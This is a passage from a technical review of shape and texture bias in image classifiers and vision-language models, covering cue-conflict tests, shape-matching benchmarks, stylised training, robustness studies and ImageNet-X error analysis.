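None of these studies isolates the effect of dataset size on shape bias. The ViT-B/16 in the table had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50, but it was also trained on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times the size of standard ImageNet. The 2021 result about training on 14 million images concerns accuracy on unusual images, not shape bias. Isolating the effect would require training the same ViT on increasingly large subsets of one dataset, with the same number of training steps each time.

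### Do language models add a preference for shape?

A chatbot that accepts images usually combines an image encoder, often CLIP's, with a large language model. Gavrikov and colleagues tested such models in two ways. In the first, they asked "Which option best describes the image?" and listed the 16 categories as lettered options. In the second, they asked for a short description, which a separate program matched to the closest category.

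Of the 19 models that could answer the lettered question, 18 chose shape more often than texture. The exception was GPT-4V, with a shape bias of 47.9%. The average shape bias was 61.6% with lettered options and 63.9% with descriptions. GPT-4V refused to answer about 10% of the questions, and 60.4% of its descriptions mentioned none of the categories. When Gavrikov and colleagues excluded those descriptions, its shape bias in the description task rose from 53.6% to 62.9%.

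They conclude that vision-language models tend towards shape in a way that a plain image encoder would not. That holds when the models are compared with an encoder like ResNet-50, but their comparison of 11 models with each model's own encoder doesn't support it. Two models had a significantly higher shape bias than their encoder, two had a significantly lower one, and the other seven showed no significant difference. The differences ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points and averaged almost exactly zero. The simplest explanation is that these models get most of their preference for shape from the encoder.

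The language model still affects individual answers. All 11 models matched an image's shape or texture less often than their encoders did, and the two didn't always fail on the same images. Gavrikov and colleagues also examined how three models distributed probability among the lettered options, and found that nearly all of it went to one option. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable options included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. The encoder had passed on information about both cues, but the language model mostly discarded one of them when answering.

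### How far can a prompt move the answer?

A user can also ask a chatbot to focus on either shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues first tried the prompt "Identify the primary shape in the image" and the same prompt with "texture" in place of "shape". Then they had a second language model write new prompts, telling it the resulting shape bias and accuracy after each attempt.

With the neutral question, InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68%. The most effective prompts for steering it towards texture lowered this to 49%, but those for steering it towards shape raised it only to 72%. Accuracy hardly changed. The second language model searched for prompts that worked on these particular images, so they may have less effect on others.

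People are only partly steerable too. Those whom Geirhos and colleagues told to name the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

Changing the image affected shape bias much more than changing the prompt did. Adding noise raised InternVL-Chat's shape bias to 91.7%, and shuffling small patches lowered it to 6.1%. Both reduced accuracy. The noise destroyed much of the texture, so the model's shape bias became nearly human even though the model was no better at recognising shapes.

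If these results apply to newer models, asking a chatbot to ignore the print on a sofa will help only a little.

### The same object in another material

Cue-conflict images are flat composites, and the model only has to name a category. *Do large language vision models understand 3D shapes?* (Eppel, 2024) instead uses solid objects and a matching task. Each picture has four panels, and the model must pick which of panels B, C and D shows an object with the same 3D shape as the one in panel A. Guessing would score 33%.

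Eppel rendered the objects in Blender and could change an object's material, orientation or surroundings, including the lighting. Each condition had 1,000 pictures. When only the surroundings changed, five of the six models scored between 95% and 98%. Turning the object made the task harder, especially when the models couldn't rely on colour. GPT-4o scored 97% when each turned object kept its original colours, but 89% when all the objects in the picture had the same material.

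In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) added newer models and 130 real photographs. They made objects from, or covered them with, materials including sand, grass and spices, and photographed them in different places.

| | Turned | New material | Turned, new material | Turned, new material and surroundings | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
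| People | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 98% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| Grok 2 | 92% | 95% | 89% | 82% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 87% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 93% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81% | 90% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 88% | 74% | 69% | 70% |

A new material alone did little damage. The two best models matched people in that condition, but it was easy because the object's outline stayed exactly the same. The first and third columns better show the effect of material on a turned object. The new material lowered the score of o4-mini by 2 points, GPT-4o by 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8. Turning an object that already had a new material lowered their scores by 7, 11 and 14 points. In this test, an unfamiliar viewpoint therefore lowered scores more than an unfamiliar surface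 did.

Small differences between models may not mean much. Eppel found that question wording could change accuracy by up to 8 points, and that short questions worked better than detailed ones. Llama 3.2 90B scored 44% in the hardest condition in the 2024 paper and 51% in the 2025 paper, while the other models included in both papers had the same scores each time.

### Flat shapes without a name

Eppel and colleagues ran a similar test with flat shapes, and patterns did much more harm there. A program extracted the shapes from ordinary photographs by picking out connected light or dark regions. Many are irregular blobs that don't resemble any particular object. The program then made each shape white on black, or filled the shape with one pattern and the background with another. Each condition had 500 pictures. The last column uses familiar outlines, such as those of cars and cats.

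| | White on black | White on black, turned | Patterned | Patterned, turned | Patterned, turned, familiar outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 94% | 83% | 92% |
| Grok 2 | 99% | 96% | 84% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 97% | 82% | 72% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91% | 95% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 90% | 73% | 63% | 79% |

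Patterns lowered the scores for turned shapes by 16 to 32 points. Texture bias may not be the whole reason, because a patterned shape on a patterned background is also harder to pick out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90% for a plain black shape on a patterned background, but 73% when the shape had a pattern too.

All five models did better with familiar outlines. Eppel and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on names and verbal descriptions and lack access to the exact shape. In a supporting experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro described each panel separately, and a second model chose the match from the descriptions alone. This method scored 68% on turned, patterned blobs, compared with 58% when Gemini was given the picture directly. However, the familiar outlines were also simpler than the blobs, which may have made them easier for the models to match even without names.

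The models also had trouble matching textures. When both the background and the outline changed, people found the matching flat texture 98% of the time, while the best models, o4-mini and GPT-4o, found it 88% of the time. If the models' only problem were relying too much on texture, they should have done better.

Convolution doesn't explain the poor scores either. Eppel and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt, which is a CNN, specifically to match flat shapes, and it scored 100% in every condition. Its training pictures were made the same way as the test pictures, which gave it an advantage, but its success means a CNN can learn to compare whole outlines across patterns and rotations when the task requires it.

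### Why a high shape bias can go with poor shape matching

A model may classify a cat with elephant skin as a cat by recognising just the ears. To match two irregular blobs, it has to compare their outlines in detail and allow for rotation, and it can't rely on naming the shapes. A model could therefore have a shape bias of 95% and still fail at matching.

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognize overall shape, using pairs of pictures made from the same pieces. For example, a picture of a wolf made by an image generator can be cut into a 4 × 4 grid and rearranged to show an elephant. The two pictures differ only in how the 16 pieces are arranged. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly, so guessing among the nine possible categories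 would score 1/81, or 1.2%.

The test separated models that look equally good on ImageNet:

| | ImageNet top-1 | Both pictures right |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without either | 84.1% | 61.1% |

The best of the 86 models approached human scores. BagNets, which can only use small squares of the image, stayed near chance. The correlation between shape bias and score was 0.64, so shape bias accounts for about 41% (0.64²) of the variation in scores. Special training that greatly raised shape bias barely changed the scores.

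Doshi and colleagues also limited which patches could exchange information in a middle layer of DINOv2. The model's score fell sharply when patches could exchange information only with those up to two steps away, but hardly changed when they could exchange it only with more distant ones. DINOv2 evidently needs to relate distant parts of the picture to score well. A model can have a high shape bias without doing this.

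There is still no direct demonstration in chatbots, because no vision-language model was given both Gavrikov and colleagues' cue-conflict test and Eppel's matching tests. GPT-4V, for example, was given only the first, and GPT-4o only the second.

### Which models have not taken these tests?

Gavrikov and colleagues' models date from early 2024 or before. The newest models in Eppel and colleagues' tests are o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025, and the only Claude model is 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Neither group tested any GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok or Llama model released in 2026, so we can't infer from their scores how often those models follow a misleading surface. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 have been tested on newer benchmarks for reflections and materials, but the results can't be converted into a shape bias.

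The use of out-of-date models is a long-standing problem in this field. Wichmann and Geirhos found that 13 abstracts at a 2022 vision science conference mentioned AlexNet, which was then ten years old, and only five mentioned transformers. They recommend that anyone who tests AlexNet should also test current models.

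## Does training for shape make classifiers more robust?

Networks trained to prefer shape often cope better with noise and other distortions. Several later experiments suggest that much of this improvement comes from the greater variety of the training images rather than from the preference for shape itself.

### How Stylized-ImageNet is made

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a random painting from a collection of 79,434. They used a fast form of style transfer called adaptive instance normalisation. A CNN turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps, and the program adjusts each of the photograph's maps:

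$$z = \sigma_s\,\frac{x - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \mu_s$$

Here $x$ is a value in the photograph's map, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are that map's mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are those of the painting's map. A second network turns the adjusted maps back into a picture.

Suppose a map of the photograph has the values 1 and 3 at two positions, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting's map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the photograph's values become 7 and 13. The second position still has the stronger response, which preserves the layout, but the mean and standard deviation now match the painting's.

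The choice of painting has nothing to do with the object, so texture no longer helps to predict the label. One lemur may end up in thick brushstrokes and the next in flat patches of colour. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 16.4% top-5 accuracy on these pictures. BagNets, which can use only small regions of an image, did badly even after training on these pictures.

### What the training changed

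Training on Stylized-ImageNet alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% but made the network much less accurate on ordinary photographs. So Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network on Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet together, then trained it further on ImageNet alone. They also tested each version as part of an object detector, using the mAP50 score, which counts a predicted box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 50%.

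| Training images | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 | Object detection (mAP50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 92.9% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 82.6% | 70.6 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 92.1% | 74.0 |
| Both together, then ImageNet | 76.7% | 93.3% | 75.1 |

The last network did better than the ordinary one in every column, but it had also trained for longer. Geirhos and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained it for 45 epochs on the combined set and 60 more on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 with the same amount of extra training would have been a fairer comparison.

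The table also gives a reason to doubt that shape bias explains the gain in detection. The network trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81% but detected objects no better than the ordinary network.

That same network was clearly better on distorted images. It beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on noise, changes in contrast and almost every other distortion in the test, although it hadn't seen any of them in training. The exception was blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this may be because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

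On ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption, the network trained on both sets together improved strongly on 13 of the 15, including three kinds of blur. Its overall error score fell from 76.7 to 69.3, where 76.7 means roughly 77% as many errors as AlexNet makes.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed these gains to the higher shape bias. They argued that noise, rain and snow easily disturb a texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable.

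### Shape or variety?

Stylised training does two things at once. It makes texture useless as a cue, and it shows the network a much wider range of appearances. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tried to separate the two effects. They worked with a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes, and compared ordinary and stylised photographs with three other kinds of training image:

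- Edge maps, which show only an object's contours. They contain shape but no texture and no variety of style.
- Edge maps with the style of a random painting.
- An equal blend of a stylised edge map and the original photograph, which brings the natural texture back.

Every network except the one trained only on ordinary photographs had a second stage of training that included ordinary photographs. All of the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in basic accuracy can't explain the results. The table gives the answers to 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and the average accuracy on 15 kinds of corrupted image.

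| Training images | Style transfer | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | No | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | No | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | Yes | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | Yes | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised photographs | Yes | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
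| Blend of stylised edge maps and photographs | Yes | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps raised the shape bias from 22% to 75%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. The most robust network had a shape bias of only 63%. All four networks trained with style transfer did better on corrupted images than the two trained without it.

Mummadi and colleagues measure shape bias by the number of shape answers, which ranks the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual ratio reverses that order because the stylised network gave almost no texture answers. Neither measure predicts which network is more robust.

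In the second stage of training, errors on edge maps counted only a hundredth as much as errors on photographs, because a larger weight reduced ordinary accuracy. This could have put edge maps at a disadvantage, but stylised edge maps had the same low weight and still gave 71.8%, compared with 62.0% for plain edge maps.

The pattern also held for larger networks and more classes. A ResNet-50 trained on edge maps classified 52.2% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 58.0% when trained on ordinary photographs and 78.2% when trained on stylised photographs. With 200 classes, training on edge maps before stylised photographs increased the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

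Taking the styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because it varies the training images strongly while keeping them close to natural photographs, and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product.

In a further experiment, they froze all the filters of the network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift each feature map, using images with one kind of corruption. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. When they retrained on stylised images instead, the number of answers based on shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network had therefore already learned features useful for both tasks, but gave them too little weight. This isn't a practical remedy for corruption, since it requires knowing the kind of corruption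 in advance.

Corrupted images are also a different problem from unusual surfaces. The study's closest test of unusual surfaces used stylised photographs. The edge-map network classified 62.3% of them correctly, compared with 42.0% for the ordinary network. Learning from contours therefore seems to help when an object's texture changes, even though it gives no general protection against noise and bad weather.

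### Does shape bias predict robustness in other networks?

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a connection between shape bias and robustness across 48 versions of ResNet-50. The versions differed only in how they were trained, and all used only ImageNet images. A change in architecture can affect both shape bias and robustness, and so create a correlation between them. With the architecture fixed, many correlations from earlier studies disappeared.

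They measured accuracy on four groups of tests:

- ordinary photographs
- corrupted or naturally difficult photographs
- sketches, cartoons and stylised pictures
- photographs with adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations to the pixels, calculated to cause an error

The clearest result was that networks with a higher shape bias had lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Only networks that strongly preferred texture did noticeably better on ImageNet-A, the set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. But the network with the strongest preference for texture, with a shape bias of 0.13, did 10.4% worse there than one with a shape bias of 0.17.

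Among networks trained on adversarial images, performance on sketches, cartoons and adversarial changes peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. Among the other networks, shape bias was moderately correlated with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and stylised pictures, but not with any other result.

Gavrikov and Keuper also tested how well each network used very fine and very coarse detail. Networks that could use some fine detail tended to do better on everything except adversarial changes. They conclude that no single bias explains how well a network handles new images. Their study is correlational, so shape bias might still help in combination with something else. The adversarially trained networks were also very similar to one another, so it is hard to tell whether the findings apply generally or only to one training recipe.

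*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared networks trained with different image alterations and found that as shape bias rose, the networks usually became better at handling changes of style and worse at handling noise. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' finding that edge maps helped with stylised photographs but not with corruption in general.

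### Other ways to change the training images

Stylized-ImageNet labels every picture by its shape. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) makes cue-conflict images from pairs of training photographs and labels each image with both classes. A chimpanzee with a lemon's texture is labelled partly as a chimpanzee and partly as a lemon. If both classes count equally, the network minimises its loss by giving each a probability of 50%, so it has to recognise both cues. The method aims to balance shape and texture rather than maximise shape bias. Hoak and colleagues report that it improved accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. However, the method requires style transfer for the training images.

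In adversarial training, a program slightly alters the pixels of each image before each training step, within a fixed limit, in whatever way most increases the network's loss. The network then trains on the altered image with the original label. This tends to raise shape bias but lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. According to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), one reason for the robustness is that the networks learn smoother filters, which block noise in individual pixels. The networks' units weren't strongly specialised for either shape or texture. Most responded to simple features that are useful for both, so a network can classify more images by shape without having many units that specialise in detecting it.

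Training images can also be restyled only in parts. In *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery*, Stillger, Hamscher and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label every pixel in near-infrared pictures from real cars. They divided computer-generated training images of roads and car interiors into irregular cells and gave some of the cells the style of a painting. Together with a step that made the generated images look like near-infrared photographs, this closed up to 63.6% of the gap between generated and real images for roads, and up to 28.4% for interiors. Those figures are for the whole procedure, and the step that imitates real photographs could improve the results without changing shape bias.

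### Learning from language

An ordinary label identifies a leopard in a picture but doesn't indicate that leopards are more like jaguars than like sofas. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tested two ways to add such information from a language model whose weights stay fixed.

Explicit guidance uses a written description of each class. The language model turns the descriptions into vectors, and training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

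$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l \rVert^2$$

$S_v$ holds the similarity between every pair of the $N$ images in a training batch, according to the image network. $S_l$ holds the similarity between the descriptions of their classes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the descriptions of leopards and jaguars are close, the penalty pushes the network to give leopard and jaguar photographs similar features. Implicit guidance replaces this penalty with a block from the language model, inserted between the image network and the final layer, so the image features have to pass through it.

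Both versions moved the networks towards shape on cue-conflict images. Their effects on accuracy differed:

| | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 77.0% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and toys) | 10.6% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |

Explicit guidance improved all four scores, so a stronger preference for shape doesn't have to reduce accuracy. It also adds no computation after training, because the program no longer uses the language model. Implicit guidance still uses the extra block after training, and it made the network worse on CIFAR-100. Explicit guidance helped against adversarial attacks of every strength, while implicit guidance helped only against strong attacks and hurt against weak ones.

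These networks learned from small datasets, and a score of 2.9% on ImageNet-A is still very low. A gain of a few points at that level may not carry over to a large classifier.

### Learning from a camera that sees edges

An event camera records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures, so it produces a strong signal at the edge of a moving object and none for a uniform wall. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used a network trained on such recordings to teach an ordinary classifier. The recordings came from an event camera pointed at ImageNet photographs on a monitor, so every photograph had a recording.

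The method is called distillation. The student, a ResNet-34, learns to give the correct label and also to match the teacher's probabilities:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{labels}} + \alpha T^2 L_{\text{teacher}}$$

In the teacher term, the program divides the scores of both networks by the temperature $T$ before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With $T = 3$, the scores of 5, 3 and 1 for sofa, jaguar and armchair become 56%, 29% and 15%, instead of 87%, 12% and 2%. The student therefore also learns which wrong classes get higher probabilities from the teacher. Kihara and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gives the labels a weight of 0.8 and the teacher a weight of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.

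Distillation raised the student's shape bias from 21.2% to 37.5% and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 73.9% to 69.7%. The student performed better than the ordinary network on greyscale images and kept more of its accuracy under JPEG compression. It performed worse under heavy pixelation, which breaks contours into steps.

Kihara and colleagues compared several remedies on the same ResNet-34. "Drawn edges" means distillation from a teacher trained on edge drawings computed from the photographs. The noise column gives the percentage points lost when they added fine-grained noise. The last column gives average accuracy on 19 other datasets, for which they retrained only the final layer.

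| Training | ImageNet | Altered hues | Sketches | Lost to noise | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 61.8% | 23.7% | 29.6 | 73.5% |
| Event camera | 69.7% | 65.4% | 28.1% | 12.2 | 75.1% |
| Drawn edges | 71.1% | 66.1% | 27.9% | 35.5 | 73.7% |
| Stylised and ordinary photographs | 72.2% | 62.3% | 30.8% | 10.3 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial images | 66.0% | 50.6% | 21.3% | 1.5 | 71.7% |
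| Images with noise | 74.4% | 62.6% | 25.4% | 16.2 | 72.7% |

Kihara and colleagues point out that only the event camera improved results on all four kinds of test. However, they had already identified three of the four as strengths of their own method, so the choice of tests favours it. Adding noise to the training images is much simpler. It improved results on three of the four and was the only remedy that didn't lower ImageNet accuracy.

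The results for drawn edges again show that a network can learn from contours without becoming more robust to noise. Drawn edges helped with sketches almost as much as the event camera did, but made the network more sensitive to noise. With adversarial training, the network lost almost no accuracy to noise, but the training made results on sketches and altered hues worse.

A stronger training recipe also reduced the event camera's advantage. With it, the ordinary network reached 75.9% on ImageNet and the distilled one 70.8%, so the gap between them grew from 4.2 to 5.1 points. The distilled network's gain on sketches shrank from 4.4 to 2.0 points.

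### Changing the network itself

*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) describes a method that suppresses all but the strongest responses within a network. If four units respond with 9, 4, 3 and 1 and only the strongest response is kept, the next layer receives 9, 0, 0 and 0. The paper presents this as a way to increase shape bias without special training images. It uses "robustness" to mean resistance to misleading textures on cue-conflict images, which is close to the definition of shape bias, so its results don't show whether the method helps with noise or adversarial changes. Suppression could also discard weak responses that carry useful information. In Kayyam's tests, the sparse CNN's advantage didn't carry over to images of digits and clothing.

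Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, modified a trained network by spacing out the positions from which each max-pooling layer takes the largest value, so that a 3 × 3 window covers a 5 × 5 area. This adds no weights. They froze all the filters and trained only the final layer, which takes little computing time.

The researchers expected the wider windows to make the network rely more on overall shape, but they compared accuracy on six small datasets rather than running a cue-conflict test. They also tested an earlier method that needs more computation, which spaces out the positions in the convolution filters and trains the whole network on ImageNet with those filters.

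| Dataset | Ordinary | Wider pooling | Wider filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Wider pooling helped with silhouettes and traffic signs but not with sketches or anime faces, so the claim that it consistently improves accuracy on shape-based images is too strong. Some of the drops in accuracy may have nothing to do with shape, because the later filters were trained with ordinary pooling and then frozen, so they could not adapt. The wider filters avoid this problem because that network was trained with them from the start, and they improved accuracy on all four datasets in which shape matters most.

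### When texture is the right cue

The same wider filters reduced accuracy on dog breeds by 26.5 percentage points. A network that relies less on fine surface detail loses information about the dogs' coats.

Sawada and colleagues therefore propose checking a dataset before changing the network. Their program smooths each image to remove fine texture while keeping strong edges, then measures how similar the result is to the original. A score near 1 means there was little texture to remove. Sketches scored 0.999 and dog breeds 0.699, and the researchers suggest using wider pooling only when the score is above 0.8.

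The score isn't a dependable guide yet. The threshold was chosen using the same six datasets, and wider pooling still lowered accuracy on two of the four that passed it. Textures scored 0.709, almost the same as dog breeds, but the wider filters did not lower accuracy on textures. A low score shows that an image contains a lot of texture, but that texture may not identify the class.

Other remedies can also lower accuracy. In Kihara and colleagues' comparison, training on stylised photographs lowered accuracy on 12 of the 19 other datasets. Compared with the ordinary network, the event-camera network did worst on food, pet breeds, tissue slides and bird species, although it did better on a set of pure textures. Training for shape may also lower accuracy on satellite images, because networks trained on them depend heavily on texture.

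Gavrikov and Keuper caution that it isn't clear whether a preference for shape makes sense in medical tasks such as detecting melanoma. That diagnosis depends on a mole's colours and internal pattern as well as its outline, and stylised training would teach a network to ignore the colours and pattern.

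## How does texture compare with other causes of failure?

Of the differences that researchers have labelled in ImageNet's own test photographs, unusual texture is associated with one of the highest error rates. But few of the photographs differ from the rest of their class mainly in texture, and those few account for only about 1% of a typical classifier's errors. Photographs with unusual poses or backgrounds are misclassified much less often but are far more common.

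### Other kinds of difficult image

Researchers have built a separate test set for each of several problems.

| Test set | What differs from ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | A program adds noise, blur or another distortion to the photograph |
| ImageNet-R | The pictures show art, cartoons, embroidery, origami and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | The pictures are black-and-white drawings |
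| ObjectNet | Household objects appear at odd angles and in unexpected parts of a home |
| ImageNet-9 | The object stays the same, but its background changes |
| ImageNet-A | The photographs are natural, but classifiers tend to get them wrong |

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark of distorted images, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They found that relative robustness, which compares how much accuracy each network loses, had hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets. For example, if distortion raised AlexNet's error rate from 40% to 75% and a ResNet's from 25% to 60%, the ResNet would make fewer errors in both cases, but both networks would lose 35 percentage points. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C has three kinds of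 noise and four kinds of blur but no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects, which are also common problems.

Hendrycks and Dietterich originally treated unusual surfaces as a separate problem. The first version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), included a second test set, ICONS-50, with new styles of known objects and unexpected members of known classes. The 2019 version replaces ICONS-50 with a test of other image changes.

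Kihara and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of several causes of failure in one network. The accuracy of their ordinary ResNet-34 fell by 12 points when hues were altered, 30 when fine noise was added and 50 on sketches. These drops depend on how strong each change is, and stronger noise would have lowered accuracy further. A sketch also removes colour and background along with texture, so the 50-point drop doesn't measure the effect of texture alone.

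*Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), by Alcorn and colleagues, is the best-known early study of odd viewpoints. It found that unusual poses easily fool networks even when the object is familiar. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes their method as an attack in which the attacker may turn a computer model of the object in any direction and uses the network's own weights to find a pose that causes an error. Such a search can show that these poses exist, but not how often a photographer would encounter them. ObjectNet comes closer to everyday conditions because it consists of real photographs.

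Few studies have varied pose and surface on the same objects. In Eppel and colleagues' matching test, turning an object lowered chatbots' scores more than changing its material did.

ImageNet-9 tests whether a network relies on an object's surroundings, as in the waterbird experiment described earlier. ImageNet-A doesn't isolate any single cause. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that its photographs come from 200 classes and cause confident errors in ResNet-50s, so low scores partly reflect how the photographs were selected, as with ImageNet-D.

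### What is unusual about each photograph?

For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people describe what was unusual about each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

An annotator saw each photograph next to three typical ones from the same class, chosen because a ResNet-50 had classified them correctly with the highest probability. The annotator ticked whichever of 16 differences applied and explained them in a few words. For example, for a cow in the sea, the annotator ticked pose, background, colour and several others, and gave "beach, far-away" as the main difference. Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the photographs and background for 71%. To avoid counting every small change, a program compared the ticked differences with the written explanation and chose one main difference per photograph.

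For each difference, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then calculated an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on photographs with that difference}}{1 - \text{accuracy on all photographs}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model's error rate on these photographs is the same as its overall error rate. One of the models, a ViT, classified 84% of all photographs correctly, so its overall error rate was 16%. Its ratio for texture was about 2.1, so it misclassified about 2.1 × 16% = 34% of the 283 photographs with an unusual texture. That is about 95 errors, compared with the 45 or so it would have made at its overall error rate.

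The 95 errors are only 1.2% of the 8,000 that the ViT made on the full set. The table gives similar estimates for ResNet-50. The ratios for texture and for several objects are published figures. Those marked "about" are approximate readings from charts of ResNet-50s trained in a separate experiment. The last column is each ratio multiplied by the share of photographs with that main difference.

| Main difference | Photographs | Error ratio | Share of all errors |
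|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 283 | 2.48 | 1.4% |
| Several objects | 41 | 2.03 | 0.2% |
| Unusual breed or type | 586 | about 1.9 | 2% |
| Small object | 1,449 | about 1.5 | 4% |
| Colour | 6,138 | about 1.1 | 14% |
| Background | 14,743 | about 1.05 | 31% |
| Pattern | 5,938 | about 0.9 | 11% |
| Pose | 15,031 | about 0.75 | 23% |

Partly hidden objects are also hard to classify. The ViT's ratios for texture, blocking by another object, and unusual breeds or types were all between 2.02 and 2.11, too close to rank the three causes. With 283 photographs, chance alone could move the texture ratio to anywhere between about 1.8 and 2.4. The ratio for blocking is even less certain, because only 80 photographs had it as their main difference.

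### Is "texture" in ImageNet-X the same thing?

The annotation form has separate boxes for texture and pattern. Its example of an unusual texture is a sheared sheep, and its example of an unusual pattern is a striped object. Vision researchers usually call both textures. A leopard-print sofa would probably count as an unusual pattern here, and the ratio for pattern is slightly below 1. Combining the two groups for ResNet-50 gives a ratio of about 0.97, because 21 times as many photographs have an unusual pattern as have an unusual texture.

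Ordinary variation in prints and stripes doesn't seem to make ImageNet photographs harder to classify. This fits Leclerc and colleagues' suggestion that training on vases with many patterns teaches a network to rely on their shape. But this finding doesn't show that a network can handle a pattern that is rare for the object's class and typical of another, such as a leopard print on a sofa.

The low ratio for pose, 0.75, also needs careful interpretation. ImageNet contains many dogs lying down or facing left, and its training set has about the same mix of differences as its validation set. A photograph that differs from typical ones mainly in pose is often easy in every other way. Alcorn and colleagues looked for poses that cause errors, so their results are compatible with the low ratio.

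### Are the labels to blame?

Some of the excess errors on unusual textures may be due to wrong labels in ImageNet. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the original labels with a corrected set and found that the original labels were least accurate for the kinds of photograph that good models did badly on. One possible reason is that a mislabelled photograph shows a different kind of thing from its labelled class, so an annotator comparing it with typical members of that class might well mark its texture, shape or type as different.

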